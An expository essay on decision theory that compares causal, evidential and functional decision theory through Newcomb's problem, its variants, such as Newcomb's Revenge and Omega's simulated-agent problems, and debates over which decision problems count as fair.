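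Lewis and Joyce don't rely on this excuse. Their defence is that the million wasn't there, whatever Rachel might have done. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* calls this the "opportunity defence" and attacks it using examples named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a typical example, a man does something of his own accord, unaware that a bystander would have forced him to do it if he had been about to do anything else. Many people say that the man had no opportunity to act otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who says so can't also use the opportunity defence. Someone who rejects the usual reading of Frankfurt's cases can still use it. One-boxers can also accept much of what causalists say. In a dialogue that opens *Riches and Rationality*, the one-boxer Erica agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks that she chose correctly.

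Descriptions of Newcomb's problem rarely specify how the predictor makes her forecasts, which is a harder problem for the reply. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where each agent comes from. She can still do better than chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem at suitable stakes. But a Scot who took both boxes would leave with $1,001,000, because the predictor isn't responding to choices at all. On the most natural reading, FDT recommends taking both boxes here. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

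He adds that no sharp line separates the two kinds. Suppose a brain state S causes people to take one box and also, by some blind process, causes money to appear in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose that a person looks at S and puts the money in. FDT's defenders will presumably want to take one box, though S causes both the choice and the money in each case, and one could replace the blind process with the person in many small steps. *Cheating Death in Damascus* doesn't make the boundary much clearer. Its FDT agent counts even an appointment book as depending on her decision function if the book reliably lists where she will be, but doesn't count her eye colour. The difference seems to be that the book's entry would have been different if she were going to decide differently. FDT still lacks the theory of logical dependence needed to say when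 that is true.

Two predictors with the same 99% record can therefore differ in whether their problem is fair, depending on how they make their predictions. The FDT reply works if the predictor models the agent's reasoning but fails if the predictor consults a table of nationalities. For methods in between, it is unclear whether the reply works.

### Whether earnings are the right measure

Schwarz's doubts about payoffs extend beyond the word "fair" to how success should be measured. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he raises this question using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The averages below assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that each agent does the same thing whatever she sees.

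| | Sees $1,000,000 | Sees an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT agent, takes one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |

The CDT agent does better in each situation either can face, but the FDT agent does better on average because she is far more often in the better one. Schwarz admits that each of them wins in a sense.

A reader replied that with a perfect predictor the comparison within columns is empty, because a CDT agent can never see the million. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but preferred to ask which theory gives better results over many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He conceded that he couldn't prove this test was better. The test amounts to comparing within columns, and it ignores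 the effect that one-boxers think an agent should care about. He also pointed out that earnings depend on what agents want. CDT agents who are proud enough to resist blackmail, or who care about one another, avoid many of the losses that selfish CDT agents suffer, so poor earnings may be due to an agent's desires rather than its procedure.

MacAskill makes the same point with a case called Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, predicted that the agent would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left and wrote a note explaining this. FDT recommends Left. MacAskill thinks it obvious that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the better outcome, a principle he calls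 Guaranteed Payoffs. He says FDT does very badly here if earnings are the measure.

Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that the measure is expected utility according to the agent's beliefs before she sees anything. He argued that every decision problem should include a way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents on everything that can happen when we do so. Almost everyone disposed to take Left finds no bomb there and saves $100. With an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar.

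MacAskill objected that this measure ignores evidence. Someone might expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, then taste both and find that she prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier beliefs, she should still choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can respond to evidence, so even by her earlier beliefs, "take whichever I turn out to like" is better than "take avocado". This reply works for the sandwich example but not for the Bomb problem, where the policy that looked best beforehand requires the agent to make a choice that she knows will burn her.

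MacAskill's remarks about his hypothetical daughter show why the two sides keep failing to address each other's arguments. With boxes filled by long-dead predictors, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know the contents, but CDT if he knew them and she didn't. Knowing the contents changes what an observer cares about, from her average payoff across the possible contents to her payoff given the actual ones.

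### Making the comparison even-handed

Wells thinks earnings are good evidence when everyone has the same opportunities. In his "Coin Toss", a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Both groups face the same odds, but those who pay lose $2,000 on average, while those who take it for free gain $1,000.

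He then adds a predictor who cannot touch the box. After the coin flip has determined the contents, she predicts whether the agent will buy the box or take it free. She then turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and she predicted "free", or off if it holds the bill and she predicted "buy". Otherwise, she sets the light by a second coin flip. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it. The averages with a perfect predictor are as follows.

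| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the box | $3,000 (1 time in 4) | −$3,667 (3 times in 4) | −$2,000 |
| Takes it free | $2,667 (3 times in 4) | −$4,000 (1 time in 4) | $1,000 |

After an EDT agent looks at the light, buying is better news than not buying, whatever the light shows. She knows beforehand that she would buy if she looked, and she would rather not buy, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box free. She averages −$1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, still takes the box free and averages $1,000. Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice, and offers causalists the line "when it's fair, why ya poor?" as a reply to the old taunt against them.

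Defenders of EDT may say that EDT agents lose only because they can't bind themselves in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that CDT agents can't bind themselves either and still do better. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that he hasn't described a problem in which his claim is true. It finds four possible decision problems in his example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in every one.

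As with the transparent boxes, one row of the table is better in both columns and worse overall, but now the causalist relies on the overall figure. This is consistent, because causalists compare agents who face the same contents. If we sort the results by what is in the box instead of by the light, taking it free is $3,000 better in both cases as well as overall. In Newcomb's problem, comparing agents who face the same contents favours two-boxing. But someone who denies that the contents are independent of the choice in the relevant sense has no reason to accept that Newcomb's problem gives people unequal opportunities.

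Wells's example also matters for procedure dominance because its predictor responds only to the agent's decision, which makes the problem fair by Yudkowsky's definition. If the example is sound, EDT earns $2,000 less than CDT in one fair problem and more than CDT in another, Newcomb's problem. Neither theory then dominates the other over fair problems, and the argument no longer depends on the smoking lesion. An agent who decides beforehand to look and take the box for free earns $1,000, as the CDT agent does. If she also decides beforehand to one-box in Newcomb's problem, she does as well as the better of the two theories in each problem.

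Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends earnings as the measure by comparing the decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug. The theorist runs thought experiments in which she varies one thing, controls for others and observes the results. She imagines the situation as the agent takes it to be, so that false beliefs don't affect the results. This serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky and Soares's clause about accurate beliefs. Greene then argues that one-boxers and two-boxers are running different experiments.

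| What varies | What the experimenter controls for | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction | Take both | Take both |
| The act | Only what the act is no evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | Take one | Take one |

The bottom row uses only causal notions. A causal decision theorist who studied theories instead of acts could therefore favour one-boxing without changing her mind about what causes what. Greene prefers this experiment because the agents who win in it also get rich when the boxes are transparent, whereas EDT's followers do not.

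This is a helpful way to see the dispute, but it still needs a rule about fairness. If we vary the theory and count everything it causes, a mind reader's prize for alphabetisers counts as an effect of being an alphabetiser. A drug trial would have the same problem if a benefactor secretly paid for better nursing for everyone who took the drug. The patients would do better because they took it, but that wouldn't show that the drug works. To exclude the mind reader's prize and keep Newcomb's predictor, Greene's experimenter has to say which effects of a theory come from its choices, and causalists and functional decision theorists disagree about that.

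### A definition that makes Newcomb's problem unfair

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post defending FDT against Bentham's Bulldog, counts Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor can simulate the agent's acts but has no information about the agent's decision theory. A reader of the post objected that the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option. Since "useful" is a causal term, the reader argued, the predictor punishes exactly those who choose by causal expected utility, so the problem is unfair. The reader offered the tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma as uncontroversially fair problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

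Someone replied that a procedure that makes better decisions over a larger class of problems is still better, whatever we call the class. The first reader answered much as Bentham's Bulldog had, that each theory makes better decisions by its own standard. The reader thought that CDT is about which act is most rational in a given situation, while FDT is about which algorithm is most rational across all situations, so a rational algorithm can produce an irrational act.

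The predictor in Newcomb's problem does not penalise all CDT agents, or only them. She also leaves the box empty for someone who takes both boxes because that option comes first alphabetically, and she fills it for a CDT agent who takes one box to avoid a fine. But with the usual stakes, two-boxing is causally better for everyone, so she would leave the same boxes empty whether she was penalising two-boxing or the causally best act. Lewis's proof also shows that no predictor could openly reward the act that is irrational under EDT, so only causalists need to ask for such problems to be excluded.

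Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the agent's psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is $1,000 better whatever the twin does, so two CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each. Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the opaque box's contents. A definition that excludes Newcomb's problem for penalising causal expected utility therefore has to exclude the twin dilemma too, even though neither twin is rewarding or punishing anyone.

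## Payoffs that depend on choices in another problem

Newcomb's predictor pays people according to what they will do in the problem they are facing. A predictor could instead pay them according to what they would do in a different problem. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz uses such a predictor to argue that one-boxers can't expect to earn more than two-boxers in general.

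Many of Schwarz's students argued for taking one box on the grounds that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the million will be there. Schwarz agrees that someone who hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should commit herself if she can, which he takes to mean turning her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. People who get no warning can't do this in time, so the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorsed having everyone commit to one-boxing now, just in case. Schwarz replied that the commitment can also matter in other problems, and described one in which it costs a million dollars.

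### Newcomb's Revenge

In "Newcomb's Revenge", the agent may again take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she concluded that the agent would take both boxes there, and otherwise left it empty. If she is right, the payoffs are as follows.

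| | Would take one box in Newcomb's problem | Would take both in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box now | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes now | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The demon wasn't predicting this choice, so everyone should now take both boxes, and FDT agents do so just as CDT agents do. The CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000. FDT and EDT agents leave with $1,000, because they would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

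Schwarz thinks Newcomb's Revenge is no more far-fetched than Newcomb's problem, and asks who knows which of the two a person is likelier to face. A reader of his post answered that people face something like Newcomb's problem all the time, whenever others judge their character to decide how far to trust them, while demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. Someone in the same thread doubted that ordinary trust has this structure, since real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. The reader is probably right that such demons are rare, but that matters only when comparing average payoffs. If Newcomb's Revenge is a fair problem, FDT doesn't dominate CDT over fair problems.

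The case came up again in 2026, when Bentham's Bulldog imagined a single box that a predictor fills with $1,000,000 only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He expected readers to call this unfair and answered that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also ties the money to the agent's judgment about a decision problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replied with the two-box version and a mirror image called "Newcomb's Apology", in which the predictor fills the opaque box for people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent's choice in the Apology has no bearing on the prediction, so she takes both boxes there too.

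| | Newcomb's Revenge | Newcomb's Apology |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each procedure earns a total of $1,002,000 across the two problems, so the differences between the procedures' payoffs cancel in an equally weighted average but not in a comparison by dominance. The same is true of a mind reader's prizes for rival procedures.

### The dilemma at hand

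The demon in Newcomb's Revenge pays anyone who took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even someone who chose between the options alphabetically. Her payments depend only on behaviour, so a rule against problems that reward a decision procedure directly doesn't exclude Newcomb's Revenge.

The clause "in the dilemma at hand" excludes her, and Yudkowsky and Soares also use it to exclude the mind reader who pays would-be two-boxers. Yudkowsky's older definition of a decision-determined problem excludes her too, because in Newcomb's Revenge the agent never faces Newcomb's problem.

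Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, the "cosmic ray problem", makes the reason for the restriction clearer. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. CDT and FDT agents take the $100. An EDT agent who expects to take the $1 reasons that she would take the $100 only if a ray had struck her, which would leave her $900 worse off, so she takes the $1. Now suppose that someone punishes everyone who would take the $100, which includes CDT and FDT agents but not this EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT's poor result in this game is no evidence against it, and it is hard to disagree, since taking the $100 was obviously the right choice.

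There is also a more general reason. If payoffs may depend on choices in other problems, nothing dominates anything, even when no one inspects the agent's procedure:

1. Take two procedures, D and D′, that return different acts in some problem Q.
2. Let P be a problem in which a predictor works out what the agent would do if she faced Q and nothing else. The predictor pays $1,000,000 to agents who would do what D′ does in Q.
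3. D earns nothing in P and D′ earns $1,000,000, so D doesn't dominate D′.

The earlier two-button proof needed a mind reader who could tell procedures apart directly. This proof needs only that the procedures would behave differently in some problem. If two procedures never behave differently, they earn the same in every problem that responds only to behaviour, so neither dominates the other in that case either. Banning direct rewards would therefore achieve very little unless payoffs were also restricted to depend only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

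Schwarz could accept all this and still object that the restriction is arbitrary. He calls the two cases "completely analogous", because Newcomb's predictor gives a million to people with a one-boxing disposition and the demon gives a million to people with a two-boxing disposition. But the loser in Newcomb's problem could have copied the winner's choice, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge the FDT agent and the CDT agent do exactly the same thing and the CDT agent still leaves a million dollars richer. By Yudkowsky's test, then, the FDT agent has no choice in Newcomb's Revenge to envy. A causal decision theorist may say that this difference is irrelevant, because in both cases the million is in place or missing before the agent chooses. That argument supports calling Newcomb's problem unfair too, but one-boxers already reject it, so it gives them no reason to count Newcomb's Revenge as fair.

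### Where one problem ends

The restriction assumes that we can tell where one decision problem ends and another begins. This is hard for procedures that choose policies, because a policy also specifies what the agent would do after observations she never makes.

Transparent Newcomb, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes, shows the difficulty. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies earn the following averages.

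| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes both | $990,010 |
| Takes one | Takes one | $990,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $11,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | $10,010 |

FDT recommends the policy in the top row. An FDT agent who sees a full box reasons that she is carrying out the computation her decision function performs when the box is full, and that the predictor has already worked out the result. So when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which the box she sees as full would probably have been empty. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see. But both would commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000 if they could, and an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold.

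Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the full box in place of the rescue. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the framing of the story.

In transparent Newcomb, an agent who sees that box B is empty has missed the million because of what she would have done if it had been full. If "the dilemma at hand" means only the choice she faces now, her payoff depends on a choice in a different problem, and transparent Newcomb is as unfair as Newcomb's Revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares can't accept that, because they count transparent Newcomb among FDT's successes. The dilemma at hand therefore has to include what the agent would do after any observation the problem might present.

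This can make a problem include more than common sense would. A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* proposed an example, which Schwarz tidied up. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him that she would have paid him only $10 if she hadn't worked out that FDT would require him to return the $9. Most people would say that Monday's payment is over and that Fred can keep his money. FDT treats the two days as one problem, in which Fred receives $20 and keeps $11 if he returns the $9, but receives only $10 if he refuses. According to FDT, he should therefore return the $9, even though he already has the $20.

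The forum user loops (2026), in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, gives a case in which FDT's payoff depends only on where one problem ends and another begins. A thousand identical agents each learn their own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. Under the policy "volunteer only if your number is 1", an agent who doesn't yet know her number expects just under $999,000. The form of FDT that chooses between policies can find such a policy, though Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for which number should volunteer. The other form chooses an act for the observation the agent has made. Loops believes this form would treat agents with different numbers as independent, in which case nobody volunteers and everyone gets nothing. An agent who treats the serial numbers as a thousand separate problems therefore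 loses almost $1,000,000 in expectation.

If "my number is 1" and "my number is 2" can belong to one problem, one can fairly ask why "this is Newcomb's problem" and "this is Newcomb's Revenge" can't. Newcomb's Revenge differs from transparent Newcomb in two ways. In transparent Newcomb, some agents see a full box and keep what they take from it, whereas nobody in Newcomb's Revenge plays Newcomb's problem for money. Also, an agent who sees a full box knows the rule the predictor used to fill it, while an agent who hears "this is Newcomb's problem" doesn't know that a demon elsewhere might pay her for her answer.

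Both differences disappear if we join the two problems. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the agent faces Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, that neither predictor errs, and that the agent knows all this beforehand. She will take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so only her policy for Newcomb's problem is in question:

One box in Newcomb's problem: ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500

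Both boxes in Newcomb's problem: ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000

An agent who compares policies now takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and earns exactly what a CDT agent earns. The joint problem is as fair as transparent Newcomb, and FDT doesn't lose in it. The main difference between transparent Newcomb and Newcomb's Revenge is therefore whether the agent knows what depends on the choice that the predictor uses when she makes it.

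Schwarz raised a version of the boundary question about FDT itself. When an FDT agent imagines her decision function giving a different output in one problem, should she hold its output in other problems fixed? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. In Newcomb's Apology, an agent who holds her answer to Newcomb's problem fixed takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If she thinks that taking both boxes now would mean taking both in Newcomb's problem too, she will expect to lose the million by doing so, and will leave $1,000 behind without gaining anything. The figure of $1,001,000 for FDT assumes that she holds her answer fixed, which is surely sensible, but FDT has no general rule that supplies this assumption. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that it can't have one, because questions about what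 would follow if a computation returned something other than what it does return are not well posed.

### What the simulated agent believes

Yudkowsky and Soares's other requirement is that the agent's beliefs be accurate, since someone who thinks she is playing checkers when she is really playing chess can lose without deciding badly. In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent who takes the boxes has accurate beliefs. But *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* supposes that the demon makes her prediction by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent falsely believes she is facing Newcomb's problem when her answer will settle the payoff in Newcomb's Revenge. The post therefore goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares and requires that, in a fair problem, the agent know everything about the situation in advance, including what kinds of simulation she might be in.

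Once the simulated agent knows the truth, FDT recommends a different choice. The agent's decision function now runs in two places with different inputs, so she can choose an output for each. She takes both boxes in both places because this pays $1,001,000, the highest figure in the table for Newcomb's Revenge, and she no longer earns less than the CDT agent.

A reader objected that this defeats the purpose of the simulation. The demon wanted to know what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, and an agent who knows about the demon's scheme is answering a different question. Someone replied that the simulated agent learns only that she might be a simulation, which is also all that the real agent knows. The reader countered that for the simulated agent to answer differently when the real one faces Newcomb's Revenge, she must know that the real one probably does face it. But then, if she hears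 "this is Newcomb's problem", she can infer that she is probably the simulation.

The reader's objection seems correct, and it shows that the post has changed the problem instead of solving it. Schwarz's demon only "tried to detect" what the agent would do, and she could do that without a simulation by looking up what the agent did in a real Newcomb's problem last year. She would then deceive nobody, and the agent's beliefs would be accurate throughout, so only the words "in the dilemma at hand" would exclude the problem.

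Full knowledge also has a side effect on Newcomb's problem. Another commenter pointed out that if the agent might be the simulation, her choice might cause the predictor to fill the box, and causal decision theorists care about that. Suppose that a CDT agent thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the real agent, and that she wants the real agent to have the money. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is real:

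½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

So she takes one box too, and FDT loses its advantage in the problem meant to show it. Bentham's Bulldog would object to this step. He says he knows he isn't a simulation, since we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a self-interested simulation wouldn't care what the real agent gets. But if the agent can tell that she is real, a defender of FDT can't also require her to consider that she might be a simulation.

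There is still good reason to exclude deception, since the right lie can make any procedure lose to a worse one. In one example from the discussion, which involves no predictors or simulations, someone tells the agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT agents all pick A and get nothing. "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends, picks B and gets $10.

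### Small stakes in one problem and large stakes in another

In one example from the same discussion, the agent knows which problems she might face but can't tell whether she is real or simulated. "Mini Newcomb" is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $1,000 or nothing in the opaque one. "Bloody Revenge" is Newcomb's Revenge with $1,000,000 in the transparent box and either $1 billion or nothing in the opaque one. The demon in Bloody Revenge fills the opaque box for people who would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. If Mini Newcomb is the only problem, an FDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000 instead of $1.

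Suppose instead that the agent thinks she might be the demon's simulation. Let r be the probability that the real problem is Bloody Revenge and 1 − r the probability that it is Mini Newcomb. If neither predictor errs and she takes both boxes in Bloody Revenge, her two policies for Mini Newcomb are worth:

One box: (1 − r) × $1,000 + r × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − r) × $1 + r × $1,001,000,000

At even odds, one-boxing is worth $500,500 and two-boxing about $500.5 million. Two-boxing is better whenever r is more than about one in a million. The FDT agent's answer to Mini Newcomb has therefore changed because of a problem she will probably never face, even though the rules of Mini Newcomb are the same.

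The commenter who devised the example concluded that no decision theory can give "an answer" to Mini Newcomb alone. The procedure must also be given the set of problems under consideration and the weight of each. Another participant accepted the reasoning but wondered what use it was. This participant thought that people are unlikely to meet such problems, and that AI systems, which might well meet them, have no reason to assume that their beliefs about which problems are likely are accurate.

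The commenter's conclusion is a little too strong, because FDT one-boxes if the agent is certain that Mini Newcomb is the only problem she could face. But the commenter's point does affect any comparison of procedures by dominance, which needs a figure for what each procedure earns in each problem. In Mini Newcomb, FDT earns $1,000 if the agent has that certainty, but $1 if she gives Bloody Revenge a one-in-a-thousand chance. The description of a problem therefore has to include which other problems the agent thinks she might face, even if she never faces them.

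## Boxes filled by simulating a named procedure

The payoff in Newcomb's Revenge depends on a person's choice in some other problem, and the alphabetical prize doesn't depend on their choices at all. In 2012 the forum user drnickbone looked for cases that were harder to dismiss, in which the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes and one procedure still earns less than its rivals. *Problematic Problems for TDT* presents two such cases. drnickbone thought them at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, and contrasted them with the plainly unfair Discrimination problem.

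### A simulated TDT agent

In Problem 1, Omega, which is known to be truthful, offers the usual two boxes. It announces that before the agent came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 either way.

A TDT agent reasons that the simulation runs her own decision function on the same input, so it returns whatever she returns:

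One box: $1,000,000

Both boxes: $0 + $1,000 = $1,000

The TDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can also follow this reasoning and conclude that the simulated agent took one box and that box B is full, so she takes both and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent does the same, because she has already worked out what the simulated agent did and her own choice gives her no further evidence about it. Both get more than TDT by the amount in box A. If Omega put nearly $1,000,000 there, they would get almost twice as much as TDT.

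Unlike in Discrimination, the room holds $1,001,000 whoever walks in, and Omega never inspects the visitor. Visitors who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and those who take both leave with $1,001,000. Judged by these payments, the problem meets Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that the outcome depend only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

The trouble shows up in what each agent would have got from the act she didn't choose. A functional decision theorist would fill in the table like this:

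| | Takes only box B | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Runs anything else | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The rows differ only in the right column, and nobody ever collects the $1,000 in the top right cell, because TDT agents don't take both boxes. One commenter thought this was really Discrimination, since what Omega puts in box B depends on the agent's choice if she runs TDT, but Omega fills it regardless if she doesn't. Another pointed out that any agent who doesn't run TDT knows she isn't the simulation, and knows this from the procedure she runs rather than from anything she decides. A causal decision theorist would put $1,001,000 in the top right cell too, so on that view the problem treats everyone alike and the TDT agent gives up $1,000.

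Lewis's comparison of Newcomb's problem with the twin prisoner's dilemma helps explain Problem 1. Two TDT twins would cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. If a CDT agent secretly replaces one of them, the other still cooperates, while the CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. In Problem 1, an agent using any rival of TDT is in the same position as this CDT agent.

Some readers doubted that the problem was coherent, because a simulated agent who faces this same problem also hears about an earlier simulation, and so on without end. But Omega needs only her answer, so it can leave her boxes empty and needn't run another simulation. It can also avoid lying to her by telling every agent that she may be a simulation. Another reader argued that TDT wins after all, because the simulated agent gets $1,000,000 too. Omega can prevent that by ending the simulation as soon as she has chosen.

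drnickbone wondered whether a TDT agent who expected such problems would want to turn herself into a CDT agent. A commenter answered that she wouldn't, because the simulated agent would make the same change and take both boxes, leaving the real one with $1,000.

### The least likely of ten boxes

The gap is much larger in Problem 2. Omega presents ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put $1,000,000 in the box the simulated agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number.

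Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the probabilities with which a TDT agent takes each box.

1. The prize is in a box with the smallest of these probabilities, so her chance of winning equals that smallest probability.
2. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10, and it is 1/10 only if they are all equal.
3. She therefore does best by choosing at random, with equal probabilities. She expects 1/10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.
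4. All ten boxes then tie, so Omega puts the prize in box 1. CDT and EDT agents can work this out. They take box 1 and get $1,000,000.

With n boxes, TDT expects $1,000,000/n and its rivals still get the whole prize.

Randomising usually protects people from anyone who tries to predict them, since nobody can profit from knowing the probabilities. It fails here because of the rule for ties. If Omega chose at random among tied boxes, everyone would have a 10% chance. One reader suggested making Omega estimate the probabilities by running the simulation repeatedly. Chance would then determine which box came up least often, so CDT agents couldn't work out where the prize was. drnickbone replied that Omega could treat boxes as tied unless, say, a billion runs showed a significant difference between them. A TDT agent might then do very slightly better than 10%, presumably by favouring box 1 by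 too little for Omega to detect.

### Tossing a coin to choose the simulation

Both problems single out TDT. In a variant from the discussion that treats TDT and CDT alike, Omega tosses a fair coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and fills box B if the simulated agent took only one box.

The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty on heads. A TDT agent's choice affects only what happens on tails:

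One box: ½ × $0 + ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Both boxes: ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $1,000

She takes one box. The CDT agent takes both and averages

½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000

(The commenter who described the variant under the original post put the CDT agent's average at $500,500, which is a slip.)

CDT earns $1,000 more than TDT even though Omega is equally likely to simulate either one. Another commenter replied that CDT was still making a mistake and merely lost less money from it than TDT did. The table shows why. It gives the average earnings of the procedure in the row for every combination of choices by two procedures that Omega is equally likely to simulate.

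| | Rival takes one box | Rival takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing yields $499,000 more than two-boxing against either rival. It fills box B whenever Omega simulates the one-boxer, which adds $500,000 to both procedures' averages, and it costs the one-boxer alone $1,000. A CDT agent gets the same $500,000 without giving up the $1,000, so she averages $1,000 more than a TDT agent. The TDT agent could close that gap by taking both boxes, but this would lower her own average by $499,000 and the CDT agent's by $500,000.

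That is a good defence of TDT's choice, but TDT still doesn't dominate CDT over any class that contains the coin-toss problem. A causal decision theorist will also object that the rows of the table are procedures, and the agent in the room can't affect which program Omega ran or what it returned. For her, taking both boxes is $1,000 better however the coin landed. The problem also isn't neutral towards procedures in general, because Omega never simulates an EDT agent, so an EDT agent can take both boxes and average $501,000 too.

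### Telling oneself apart from the simulation

A TDT agent would earn more in Problem 1 if she knew that she wasn't the agent Omega had simulated. In a follow-up post, *Sneaky strategies for TDT* (2012), drnickbone considered a strategy in which the agent takes both boxes if she can prove that she isn't the simulated agent, and one box otherwise.

If Omega reveals the simulated agent's full source code, including her beliefs, preferences and computing limits as she entered the room, the real agent can easily compare it with her own. Any difference proves that she isn't the simulation. If Omega doesn't show the real agent her own code, she may be able to generate it with a quine, a program that prints its own text.

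A commenter on the original post imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a comment giving the program's name. If Omega simulated Alice, Alice has to take one box, and she gets $1,000,000. Bob sees the different comment, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, which doesn't reduce Alice's payoff.

The worry is that Alice and Bob would defect against each other in the twin prisoner's dilemma. TDT agents cooperate there because each expects the other to choose as she does. If a stray comment is enough to stop Bob expecting this of Alice, both get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A trick that gains $1,000 in one problem would then lose $999,000 in another, and TDT agents would cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Near-copies could easily be common. One commenter imagined a stock-market program with hundreds of nearly identical copies already trading, where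 a copy that couldn't predict the others from its own behaviour would do worse.

Alice and Bob's inventor thought that the two programs could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and still choose differently in Problem 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, each faces a program that differs from itself only in a comment. Their situations are the same, so they choose alike and cooperate. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice faces a simulation of her own exact code, while Bob faces a simulation of Alice's. Their situations differ, so their choices can differ too. This seems right, because two calculators have to agree only if someone enters the same sum in both.

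It is still hard to say which differences matter. Another reader imagined a TDT variant that acts differently only when there is a walrus nearby. With no walrus around, the variant may well choose exactly as the simulated agent does. To exploit the difference, it would first have to work out whether the two choices are linked in this problem, without yet knowing either choice. The reader thought this would be extremely hard in general, though much easier when the agents are the same.

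Omega can still defeat the strategy by revealing less. If it says only that it drew the simulated program at random from all TDT programs, no TDT agent can prove that she isn't the simulation. TDT agents therefore all take one box, while CDT agents take both.

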